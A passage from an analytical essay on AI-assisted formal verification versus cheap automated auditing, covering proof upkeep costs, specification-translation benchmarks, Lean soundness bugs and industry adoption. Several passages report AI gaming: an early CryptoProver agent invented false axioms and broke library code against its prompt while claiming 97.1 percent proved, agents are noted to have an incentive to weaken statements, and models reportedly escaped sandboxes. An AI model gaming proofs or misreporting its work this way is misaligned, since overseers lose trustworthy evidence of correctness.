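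Updating such proofs by hand after every change would be very tedious. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents do this 26 times as xv6 changed, and have timings for 25 of the updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The quickest took two minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours because an extra check in the new code changed a specification and moved most of the kernel's functions. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8 percent of the agents' time on the project.

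At list prices, the project cost about $48 per agent hour. At that rate, the median update would cost about $28, the average one $76 and the slowest nearly $600. This weakens the argument that scans are much easier to repeat than proofs. Updating a proof can cost little more than running a scan, which cost up to $20 in the OpenBSD campaign. Someone also has to triage the scan's results.

The cheap updates were mostly mechanical, but changing a specification took much longer, because strengthening it for one function can require changes in many files. While proving the theorem about "echo hello world", the researchers repeatedly found that a specification was slightly too weak, and each correction took about an hour. Agents were also worse at revising existing proofs than at writing new ones, and tended to return to the old design. xv6 mostly received fixes, whereas a product that gains features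 every month would need many specification changes.

The models of the hardware change too. The researchers updated their RISC-V model three times. One update, which took significant effort, corrected an error they had found in the model. The error could make a page of memory accessible again after another processor core had removed access to it.

An agent translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version is about half as long and takes a fifth of the time to check. Checking the Rocq version takes 81 minutes on a server with 24 processor cores, which is a long wait for a programmer, but the server time costs little.

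The agents' proofs could also leave a software maker dependent on AI tools. To make checking faster, the agents often spelled out each step instead of using Rocq's general-purpose automation, which human experts rely on to keep proofs short. More than a million lines of such proofs would be very hard for people to maintain if the maker lost access to a good model or the model's price rose.

### Comparing the price with an audit

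An audit of the same code would still be much cheaper. For example, a hundred runs on a kernel the size of xv6, at $20 each, would cost $2,000. If they produced 40 candidate reports and each took an hour to validate at $150 an hour, validation would add $6,000. The total would be $8,000 before repairs, about a thirtieth of what the proof cost.

The proof is also an expensive way to find bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program, which silently stopped reading when it reached a very long line. At $250,000 for 11 bugs, each cost nearly $23,000. In the Windows kernel search, each bug cost between $11 and $180 in tokens, although those figures exclude validation and concern different software. A software maker should therefore buy a proof only to rule out the flaws it covers.

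The lower price changes which proofs are worth buying. In the earlier illustration, an audit by a model left two flaws, each of which would cost $1 million if attackers exploited it. A proof that ruled out both could save at most $2 million. At seL4's price of $500 a line, a proof for a program as long as xv6 would cost $3.3 million, more than it could save. At $250,000, the same proof is worth buying if attackers have more than a 12.5 percent chance of exploiting each flaw.

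Most makers still can't afford to verify large programs. At $38 a line, a proof for curl's 176,000 lines would cost about $6.7 million, and the price per line might well be higher because more parts of the program affect one another. Small components are much more affordable. In the example about European repair duties, once models had halved the cost of repairs, the verified parser was worth buying only if it cost less than $80,000. At $38 a line, that would pay for a parser of about 2,100 lines, and a parser is usually much simpler to verify than a kernel that runs on several processor cores.

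## What a proof leaves uncovered

A maker that spends $80,000 on a verified parser can still ship a vulnerable product. The specification may not match what the maker intended, or the proof may apply to a mathematical model that differs from the real code. The proof checker and other software the proof relies on can have bugs. The product may also have a kind of flaw that the theorem doesn't cover.

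### When the specification doesn't match the intention

The step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" is wrong, because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x, or 45. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave this step to Kimina, a language model that translates mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. When the step had the correct answer, 45, Kimina declared x to be a real number.

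To measure how often translation into Lean changes a statement's meaning, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had already checked, and had a language model make each one false with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If a false step becomes a provable statement, the translation has changed its meaning. This happened often with all four systems that specialise in translation. On the harder problems it happened most with Goedel, the system that was best at translating correct steps. It was much rarer with Claude Opus 4.7 and three other general-purpose models. The researchers suspect that the cause is the specialised systems' training, which rewards statements that have proofs.

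*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean version wouldn't compile with the mistake, so the system corrected the mistake. In software, a correction like that could hide the bug that the maker wanted the proof to expose.

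*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 198 of them (87.2 percent), but two language models judging the translations accepted only 131 (57.7 percent of the 227). Human reviewers checked the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations the judges rejected.

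Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced Lean that compiled on the first attempt for at least 94 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 percent. A review of the 54 rejected translations found only four real errors and attributed the other rejections to the judge or the textbook. The true error rate may be higher, because Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

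Specifying what a program should do is often harder than stating a textbook theorem. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They used Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. For example, a problem might ask for the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the answer to be the position of some 20 also allows 3, so a program that wrongly returns 3 could still be proved to meet the specification.

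The researchers ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed on 77.8 percent of the problems. Other leading models scored 51 to 58 percent, and open-weight models 21 to 26 percent. Models often failed to write a correct specification even when they could write a correct program for the same problem. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong answers, and others rejected right ones.

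The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, though perhaps not by as much as they did on textbook mathematics. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), an October study of specifications for C programs, found that stronger models wrote more valid specifications but did not improve as much at capturing the requirement.

Makers are likely to notice a specification that demands too much, because the proof fails. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, so nobody can prove it. A specification that demands too little is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and is often easier than a proof of the right statement. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the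 statement.

People can also assume that a proof covers more than its authors intended. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the results came with Lean proofs could easily assume it did.

### When the formal model doesn't match the code

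etcd is a database that keeps copies of the same data consistent on several computers, using a published method called Raft. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd's version of Raft, they got essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It was well formed and ran without errors, but it had very little to do with etcd's code.

The same researchers built *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write formal models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check critical systems. The researchers record the real program as it runs and split the recording into steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They test whether the formal model allows each step. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that leading language models scored close to 100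 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on this comparison with the real program and 41 percent on whether their formal models had the required safety properties.

Claude Sonnet made two mistakes in its formal model of ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Sonnet's model kept both, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in practice. The second mistake is worse for a proof. A ZooKeeper server that receives a message from a later election round updates its own round number and then processes the message. Sonnet's model ignored such messages, so a safety proof about the model would not cover situations that real servers encounter in every election.

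The team has since built an agent, Specula, that gets a perfect score on the current tasks. But the comparison covers only behaviour that appears in the recordings, and in one case, one of a lock's actions never appeared in its recordings. Software can also generate the formal model directly from the program, as it did for the 123 libraries, so that no language model has to interpret the code. The proof still depends on a model of the processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in theirs.

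### Bugs in the trusted base

Fuzzing lean-zip, the verified version of zlib, showed how a verified program can fail because of the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude wouldn't know it had been verified, and then telling Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files based on known kinds of zlib flaw. It found two bugs, both outside the proofs.

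The more serious bug was the memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if n was 2^64 − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. Every version of Lean had this bug at the time. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that part. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size in exabytes crashed the program.

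A bug in Lean's kernel is worse in one respect, because it can make the proof itself worthless. Lean lets people define types in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. For nested definitions like this, the kernel generates a helper definition. Until July 2026, the kernel dropped any argument in the original definition that the helper didn't use, and never checked it. Somebody could put an invalid expression in such an argument and use it to prove that 0 = 1, from which every other statement follows.

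On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited this bug, which Kiran Gopinathan traced to the kernel and reported three days later. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on the forum Tildes, skybrian excerpted de Moura's explanation of why nanoda, the main independent checker, had accepted the proof too. nanoda did check the argument, but an unrelated bug made it accept this kind of invalid expression. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

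On 28 July, Lean (2026) released a repaired kernel that checks the missing arguments. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned that anyone who had used Lean proofs as evidence for an official security certificate would need to recheck them with a repaired version.

Language models are finding more of these bugs. Lean's developers had already fixed a different kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. They fixed two more on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to report one of them and to produce a false proof that exploited the other. nanoda rejected the false proofs based on the first bug but accepted one based on the second.

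*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) describes a problem outside Lean's kernel. Lean's logical definition of a function for cutting text returned an empty string in one extreme case, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Ilunga used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick works only if the proof treats the results of compiled code as evidence. Lean lists that as an extra assumption, so a careful reader would have noticed it.

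A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs, since the false proofs relied on deliberately strange definitions or extreme values. A model that will do anything to finish a proof is a bigger worry, and Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that this is "going to keep happening". Makers can reduce the risk with little effort by running each proof through several up-to-date checkers, but those checkers need to be truly independent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker that its developer has partly verified, and that work exposed an earlier soundness bug. The checker still had the July bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

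### How many flaws a memory-safety proof would prevent

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists the type of flaw for public findings, so readers can estimate how many of them a proof of memory safety would have prevented. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 95 public CVE records.

| Type of flaw | Records |
|---|---|
| Writing outside the permitted memory | 45 |
| Using memory after releasing it | 15 |
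| Reading outside the permitted memory | 5 |
| Integer errors and a stack overflow, probably also memory errors | 3 |
| Faulty checks of certificates, signatures or authenticity | 7 |
| Letting an attacker insert commands, code or queries | 6 |
| Login and permission errors | 5 |
| Unsafe file paths or links | 3 |
| Weak use of cryptography | 2 |
| Endless loops or recursion | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

A memory-safety proof that covered all the affected code would have prevented 65 of the 95 (68 percent), and probably the next three as well (72 percent). If it also showed that the program always finishes, as the proofs about the 123 libraries do for each fuzz test, it would have prevented the endless loops and recursion too, bringing the total to 74 percent. Some flaws have more than one record, so counting each flaw once, and including those with only a GitHub advisory, gives 64 memory errors out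 of 98, or 65 percent.

These shares are probably too high for software in general. Many of the programs on the list are written in C or C++, and memory errors are the easiest flaws for a model to confirm. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 17 percent of curl's vulnerabilities.

The share of memory errors also differs greatly between programs on the dashboard. All 12 records for the office suite LibreOffice are memory errors, compared with six of the 13 for wolfSSL, an encryption library. None of the records for web software such as Mastodon and Joomla are memory errors, since those programs use languages that already prevent most of them. Four of the ten records marked critical concern other kinds of flaw, including one in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates for any website.

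A stronger theorem, such as one stating that the library accepts only certificates with valid signatures, could have covered the forged certificates. Other problems are harder to cover. If a program compares a guessed password with the real one and stops at the first wrong character, it always gives the right answer, but the time it takes reveals how many characters were correct. A theorem about the program's answers doesn't cover timing. A proof that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't show that the method is hard to break. To prove that users see only what they should, somebody first has to write down who may see what, and many software makers have never done so in full.

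### How well proofs have held up

Verified software has held up well in the areas its proofs cover. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. If the same program gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

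The bugs found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its front end, which its developers had not verified. Researchers found no bugs in its middle part, which transforms and optimises the program, but they did find bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested, according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found much the same in software that coordinates several computers. They reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. According to a longer extract that Faria (2017) posted to a mailing list as *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, the supporting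 tools and the "shim" that connects the verified code to the rest of the system. The researchers searched the verified protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs, in sharp contrast to the known bugs in unverified systems.

Jones (2017) objected that this was the wrong comparison, and that the right one is which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, because people who verify software are unusually careful, and the same money spent on testing would also have removed many bugs. But it concerns whether a proof is good value and doesn't cast doubt on the proofs themselves. In lean-zip, CompCert and the three distributed systems, almost all the known bugs were in places where a reader of the theorem and its assumptions could have expected them.

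### Where automated auditing can look

Auditing is most useful on the unverified code around a proof, where the bugs in lean-zip and many of those in Fonseca's study turned up. An auditor who trusts the proof need not look for the flaws it rules out and can spend the whole budget on the rest. The runtime and the proof checker are also good targets, because fixing a bug in either helps everyone who relies on it. They change less often than most products, so repeated searches have a better chance of finding all their flaws.

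Auditors can also test a specification by running it, which is better than only reading it. Agarwal and colleagues found that a language model judging specifications by reading them missed 26 percent of the failures their tests caught. The hacks exposed failures that the official tests had missed, and the measured success rate fell steadily as the researchers added tests. A maker could have a model propose wrong outputs for its own program, then check that the specification rejects them. Such tests might settle whether a system carries out a request at most once, an example given in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*. If the specification leaves this open, a verified payment system could charge a customer twice.

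A second easy check is to look for an input that meets all of a theorem's assumptions. No input does so for the theorem about 3^x = 5, so the check would expose the problem immediately. It would not have exposed the faulty theorem about crashes in xv6, which assumes a fresh disk, because that assumption can be true, though not after a real crash. To find that fault, an auditor would have had to compare the assumption with how people use the system.

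Models also find some permission errors, which don't cause crashes. One listed on Anthropic's dashboard was in Gitea, a code-hosting program, and let someone whose key was limited to one repository copy data from other repositories. The intended rule was obvious there. When it isn't, a model can only report that a user can see something, and the program's maker has to decide whether that is a flaw. Once the maker writes that decision down, an auditor can test other parts of the program against it, and it can become part of the specification for a proof.

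## Where formal verification is being adopted, and what competes with it

Most of the organisations that paid for proofs before 2025 could already specify precisely what their software had to do, or had a regulator that required them to. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) describe 32 deployed verified systems and confirm that 21 were still active. Nineteen of the 32 were compilers, code libraries or operating systems, and seven more were for aviation, transport or a nuclear plant. Apart from research prototypes, they found no application with a verified graphical interface.

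### Who paid for proofs before 2025

Safety regulators created some of the earliest demand for formal verification. British air-traffic controllers have used a planning tool called iFACTS since 2011, which had to meet the Civil Aviation Authority's software standard. Its developers mainly proved that its 250,000 lines of code never fail with an overflow, a division by zero or a similar error. Their proof software completed nearly 99 percent of about 153,000 steps automatically.

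At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, checking 150,000 lines of reactor protection software against their specification took about 250 person-years. The work produced about 2,000 comments, none of which concerned a major problem. This was a very inefficient way to find bugs, but the operator needed evidence that the software met the nuclear inspectorate's very demanding reliability requirements.

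Some certification standards require, allow or recommend formal methods. The highest level of the Common Criteria, EAL7, requires a formally verified design, and Huang and colleagues say several projects on small operating-system kernels were aiming for it. The current standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has a supplement that lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis but doesn't require them to. The European railway standard "highly recommends" formal methods at its two highest safety levels. Very few products need any of these certifications, so they can't create much demand in the wider software industry.

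Chip makers use proofs because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. A faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification’s Usefulness Widens* attributes more recent growth in their use to chips with more features and longer lives, which make gaps in testing harder to accept. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in chip design, found that verification takes about half of a project's time. That figure includes simulation, which is a form of testing, so it doesn't show how much time goes to proofs.

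Cryptographic libraries suit formal verification because they are small, change slowly and implement published standards. Programmers usually avoid clever optimisations that might introduce a mistake, but the developers of one such library, HACL*, could prove that theirs were correct. As a result, their version of a common encryption routine ran about 2.2 percent faster than the previous record holder. Amazon has used proofs about its encryption library, s2n, partly to show customers how it establishes security.

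Smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain, are also short, and thefts from them are hard to reverse. Certora (2025), which makes a prover for them, says it has helped secure more than $100 billion. That figure is the value held in the contracts, and nobody knows how much of it thieves would otherwise have taken.

In all these fields, failure is very expensive or hard to undo, and someone can state the requirement. Small size matters less than one might expect. iFACTS is larger than curl, and the iFACTS developers made verification manageable by proving a fairly modest property about most of the code. Stable code also helps, but several projects reported that checking a new version took far less work than the first proof. Checking small changes to iFACTS took seconds.

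Proving software correct doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. ExpressOS, a verified phone operating system, would have prevented 364 of the 383 known vulnerabilities its developers examined, but users didn't adopt it, mainly because it worked poorly with existing code. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this reluctance as a barrier alongside missing tools and high costs, and predicts that organisational inertia will persist for some time even if AI makes proofs cheaper.

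### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The clearest new example of a shipped product with a formal proof comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out virtual machines. Several customers' machines can share a physical server, so a flaw in the software that separates them could expose all of their data. Mulligan (2025) announced a formally verified component that enforces this separation in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS has since made it available on every server with its Graviton5 processor, and InfoQ (2026) dates the release to June.

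The component does little else. Amazon's larger, unverified control software still creates, schedules and moves the virtual machines, but it must go through the verified component to do anything that touches a customer's machine. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, the proof has more than 330,000 lines. Amazon announced it four months before Mythos Preview, so fear of that model can't have prompted it. It seems to continue the older pattern of verifying small pieces of code that have a clear requirement and whose failure would be disastrous.

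Amazon also employs de Moura, Lean's creator, as Lorica mentions. The company uses Lean for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove properties of a Lean model of Cedar and test the real program against that model. Tolmach and Klaus suggest this combination of proof and testing.

Security auditors have taken up formal methods more cautiously. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) warns that a proof about a simplified model can create false confidence in the real system. An audit lasts a few weeks, the client's code is often still changing, and many clients have no complete specification. Least Authority therefore uses solvers and Lean mainly to look for cases that break an expected property, and its auditors then trace those cases back to the code. Building the model also shows them which parts of the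 system it can't represent, such as networking code, which they review by hand.

Most of the other news from 2026 is about demonstrations. Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal are probably the most impressive, because they connect the protocol's security to the machine instructions in Signal's real library. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports over three million lines of proof, while the technical report by Chaudhuri and colleagues reports about 6.5 million. People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

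The proofs about 123 open-source libraries took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications it couldn't prove. Leip calls the x86 work a research preview. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that found genuine bugs in a drone's autopilot. It also proved over 1,200 theorems about three real programs, though that number means little without knowing what was proved. *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* (Valim, 2026) presents a tool for two languages used in web services. Valim has used it to prove that encoding and then decoding data with Erlang's standard functions for a common format returns the original data. The tool has also exposed bugs in Elixir's type system.

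Investors are also funding formal verification startups. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that &Truth, which Barrett co-founded, raised $70 million in October. The company was less than a year old and still developing its tools. Keles says the number of such startups has "skyrocketed" and names Harmonic, which verifies C programs and hardware designs, as one that has begun to show economic value.

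None of this shows how many products contain verified code, and no survey appears to have counted them before and after auditing became cheap. Huang and colleagues found that new projects had begun at a nearly constant rate from 2005, but they stopped collecting candidates in October 2021. In *Formal methods in dependable systems engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) found that professionals intended to use formal methods more, but intentions are weaker evidence of adoption than actual use. More recent studies rely on interviews. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, and *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners, whose difficulties included maintaining proofs.

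Experts describe the adoption of formal verification very differently. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by Chapman, Cleaveland and colleagues, says companies apply formal methods widely, but it includes many techniques that are much lighter than a full proof. Chiari (2025) sees isolated use and rather few success stories, some of them anecdotal. Keles thinks AI has made verification mainstream, whereas Galois still calls verified systems rare and expensive. Keles and Galois could both be right if many more people are now trying to prove things about software but few of the results have reached products.

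### Rivals for the same money

The compiler for a memory-safe language repeats its checks every time somebody builds the program, so upkeep takes little effort. Google uses memory-safe languages for new Android code and leaves most old code alone, which avoids much of the work of rewriting it. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

AI models could make it cheaper to rewrite software in memory-safe languages. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR to translate C automatically into Rust, one such language. Galois says such projects already show that AI can make large-scale translation practical, but it wants proof that the new program behaves like the old one. Unusually, the old program largely serves as the specification for this proof, so people only have to decide what should happen where the old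 program misused memory. Translation could therefore reduce demand for proofs of memory safety and increase demand for proofs that translated programs behave like the originals.

Processors can also catch memory errors. In Arm's memory tagging, each 16-byte block of memory has one of 16 tags, and a pointer must have the matching tag to access the block. If tags are random, a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of going undetected, and an exploit that needs two independent stray accesses has a 1 in 256 chance. An attacker who can learn the tags has better odds. Tagging doesn't remove the underlying flaw, but attempts to exploit it usually crash the program. It doesn't require rewriting the software, but it works only on processors that support it.

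A sandbox protects against any kind of flaw in the code inside it, but programmers have to divide the program into parts, decide what each part may do, and revise those rules as the program changes. Models have already escaped some sandboxes, so the barrier itself needs to be sound. A good sandbox makes proving the code inside correct less useful and proving the barrier correct more useful. Amazon's verified component is such a barrier.

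Among the alternatives to formal verification, continuous scanning is the easiest to adopt. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free periodic scans with the company's strongest models, which volunteer maintainers would find hard to refuse. It reports that models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

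| Method | What it does about flaws | Main cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Prevents most memory errors | Rewriting old code | Low |
| Memory tagging | Turns most memory exploits into crashes | New processors | Low |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage from flaws inside it | Dividing up the program | Revising the rules as the program changes |
| Continuous scanning | Finds some flaws of every kind | Triage and repair | Repeated for every change and every better model |
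| Proof | Rules out every flaw the theorem covers | Specification and proof | Low for small fixes, high when the specification changes |

Proofs of memory safety face the most competition because four other methods address the same errors. There are far fewer substitutes for proofs that a program computes correct results or shows data only to authorized people.

### A cryptographic library

Cheap auditing will probably encourage formal proofs of cryptographic code. A cryptographic routine can compute a wrong answer without crashing and give away a secret key. A memory-safe language doesn't correct faulty arithmetic, and a sandbox can't help if the output itself does the damage. Scans find such mistakes, including the seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL, but each bug found is also a reason to wonder what the scan missed.

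The price has also fallen a long way. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that wrote a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's developers had already verified it in a focused five-month effort by three people, which would cost about $275,000 if all three worked full time at $1,000 a day each. This comparison greatly exaggerates the saving, because the researchers gave CryptoProver the descriptions of what the library's public functions must do and a collection of trusted mathematical facts. Two of the researchers have ties to &Truth. But CryptoProver also verified a second library, chacha20, which had no earlier proof to draw on, against a specification that people wrote from the published standard.

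An early version of the agent shows why such a low price needs checking. It reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of curve25519-dalek, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. Five more proofs had broken other parts of the library. The prompt had forbidden both, but the agent did them anyway. It never broke the only rule enforced by software, which was not to change the statement it had to prove. The final version enforces all these rules with software.

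The chacha20 proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors, so a lot of code still needs auditing. The forecast would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, the most widely used libraries had been scanned for years but had few new proofs, or if maintainers had not updated existing proofs when the code changed.

### A media parser

For the photo viewer, cheap auditing is more likely to displace proof, though this is the closest of the four cases. The typical flaw is a memory error, which scans and the other rival methods handle best. Firefox already runs several outside libraries, including one that reads audio files, in small sandboxes. If a maker rewrites a parser in Rust and sandboxes it, a proof of memory safety would add little protection except against crashes. It is hard to specify what a stronger proof should show, because viewers often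 have to open slightly damaged files that break the official format.

Small parsers for strict formats are an exception, especially in network equipment or the code that starts a computer. With a tool such as EverParse, the proof takes little extra work.

No-crash proofs like those Anthropic and Theorem produced could make this forecast wrong, since they need only an existing fuzz test and can be cheap to update. A sign of this would be that maintainers of popular image and video libraries rerun such proofs for every release without funding from an AI company. Repeated attacks through parsers that were already memory-safe and sandboxed would also make proofs more attractive.

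### A business web application

Proofs of whole web applications will probably remain rare, and cheap auditing makes them less likely because developers can scan their code without writing a specification. The worst flaws in web applications tend to be mistakes about who may see or change something, and those rules change with the product, which may be updated daily. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can't settle it.

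CoCon, a web system for managing academic conferences, is the best evidence that a proof is possible. Its developers proved that the core reveals confidential information, such as reviews, only under the agreed conditions. The proof took three person-months. When they ran a second conference on CoCon, they found a bug that could have violated users' privacy. The bug was in the web interface, which the proof didn't cover. CoCon had about 180 users over its two conferences, which is tiny by commercial standards.

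Newer tools are still at an early stage. Fernanda's *New open tool* introduces lemmafit, which has Claude write an application's logic in a form that a prover can check. Lemmafit can guarantee, for example, that the quantity in a shopping cart never goes below zero, but the first version works only for new projects. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site, written in Lean, that passes the official tests. Its developer called it "somewhat" ready for production and "partly" correct by construction. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, though the developer also proved a few properties.

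Proofs make more sense for components that thousands of applications share, such as Cedar, and web developers can benefit from those without reading the proofs. The forecast would be wrong if large business-software companies began to offer customers a machine-checked guarantee that no customer can see another's data, and kept it valid for a year while adding features.

### An unsupported device

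When a maker stops updating a camera or router, nobody can install a repaired version, whether or not it has been formally verified. Nor can anyone move the device to memory-safe code or a better processor. Cheap auditing therefore neither displaces nor encourages formal verification for these devices. It is useful mainly for deciding which ones to isolate or replace first.

Mistakes in a device that will never receive an update are permanent, as they are in a chip, so proving its code correct before it is sold could be worth more than it would be for software that updates itself. But makers of cheap devices rarely pay for the harm their flaws cause, so they have little reason to pay for a proof. If they did, it would make sense to start with the code that boots the device and installs its updates, because a sound update mechanism lets someone repair the rest.

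The forecast could prove wrong for old devices as well if outsiders learned to repair a device's compiled software without the maker's help. Owners would want to know that a patch changed nothing except the flaw it was meant to fix. Proofs about machine code could show that, and cheap auditing would then create demand for those proofs by finding flaws to patch. This would require a legal and practical way to install the patches, which many devices lack.
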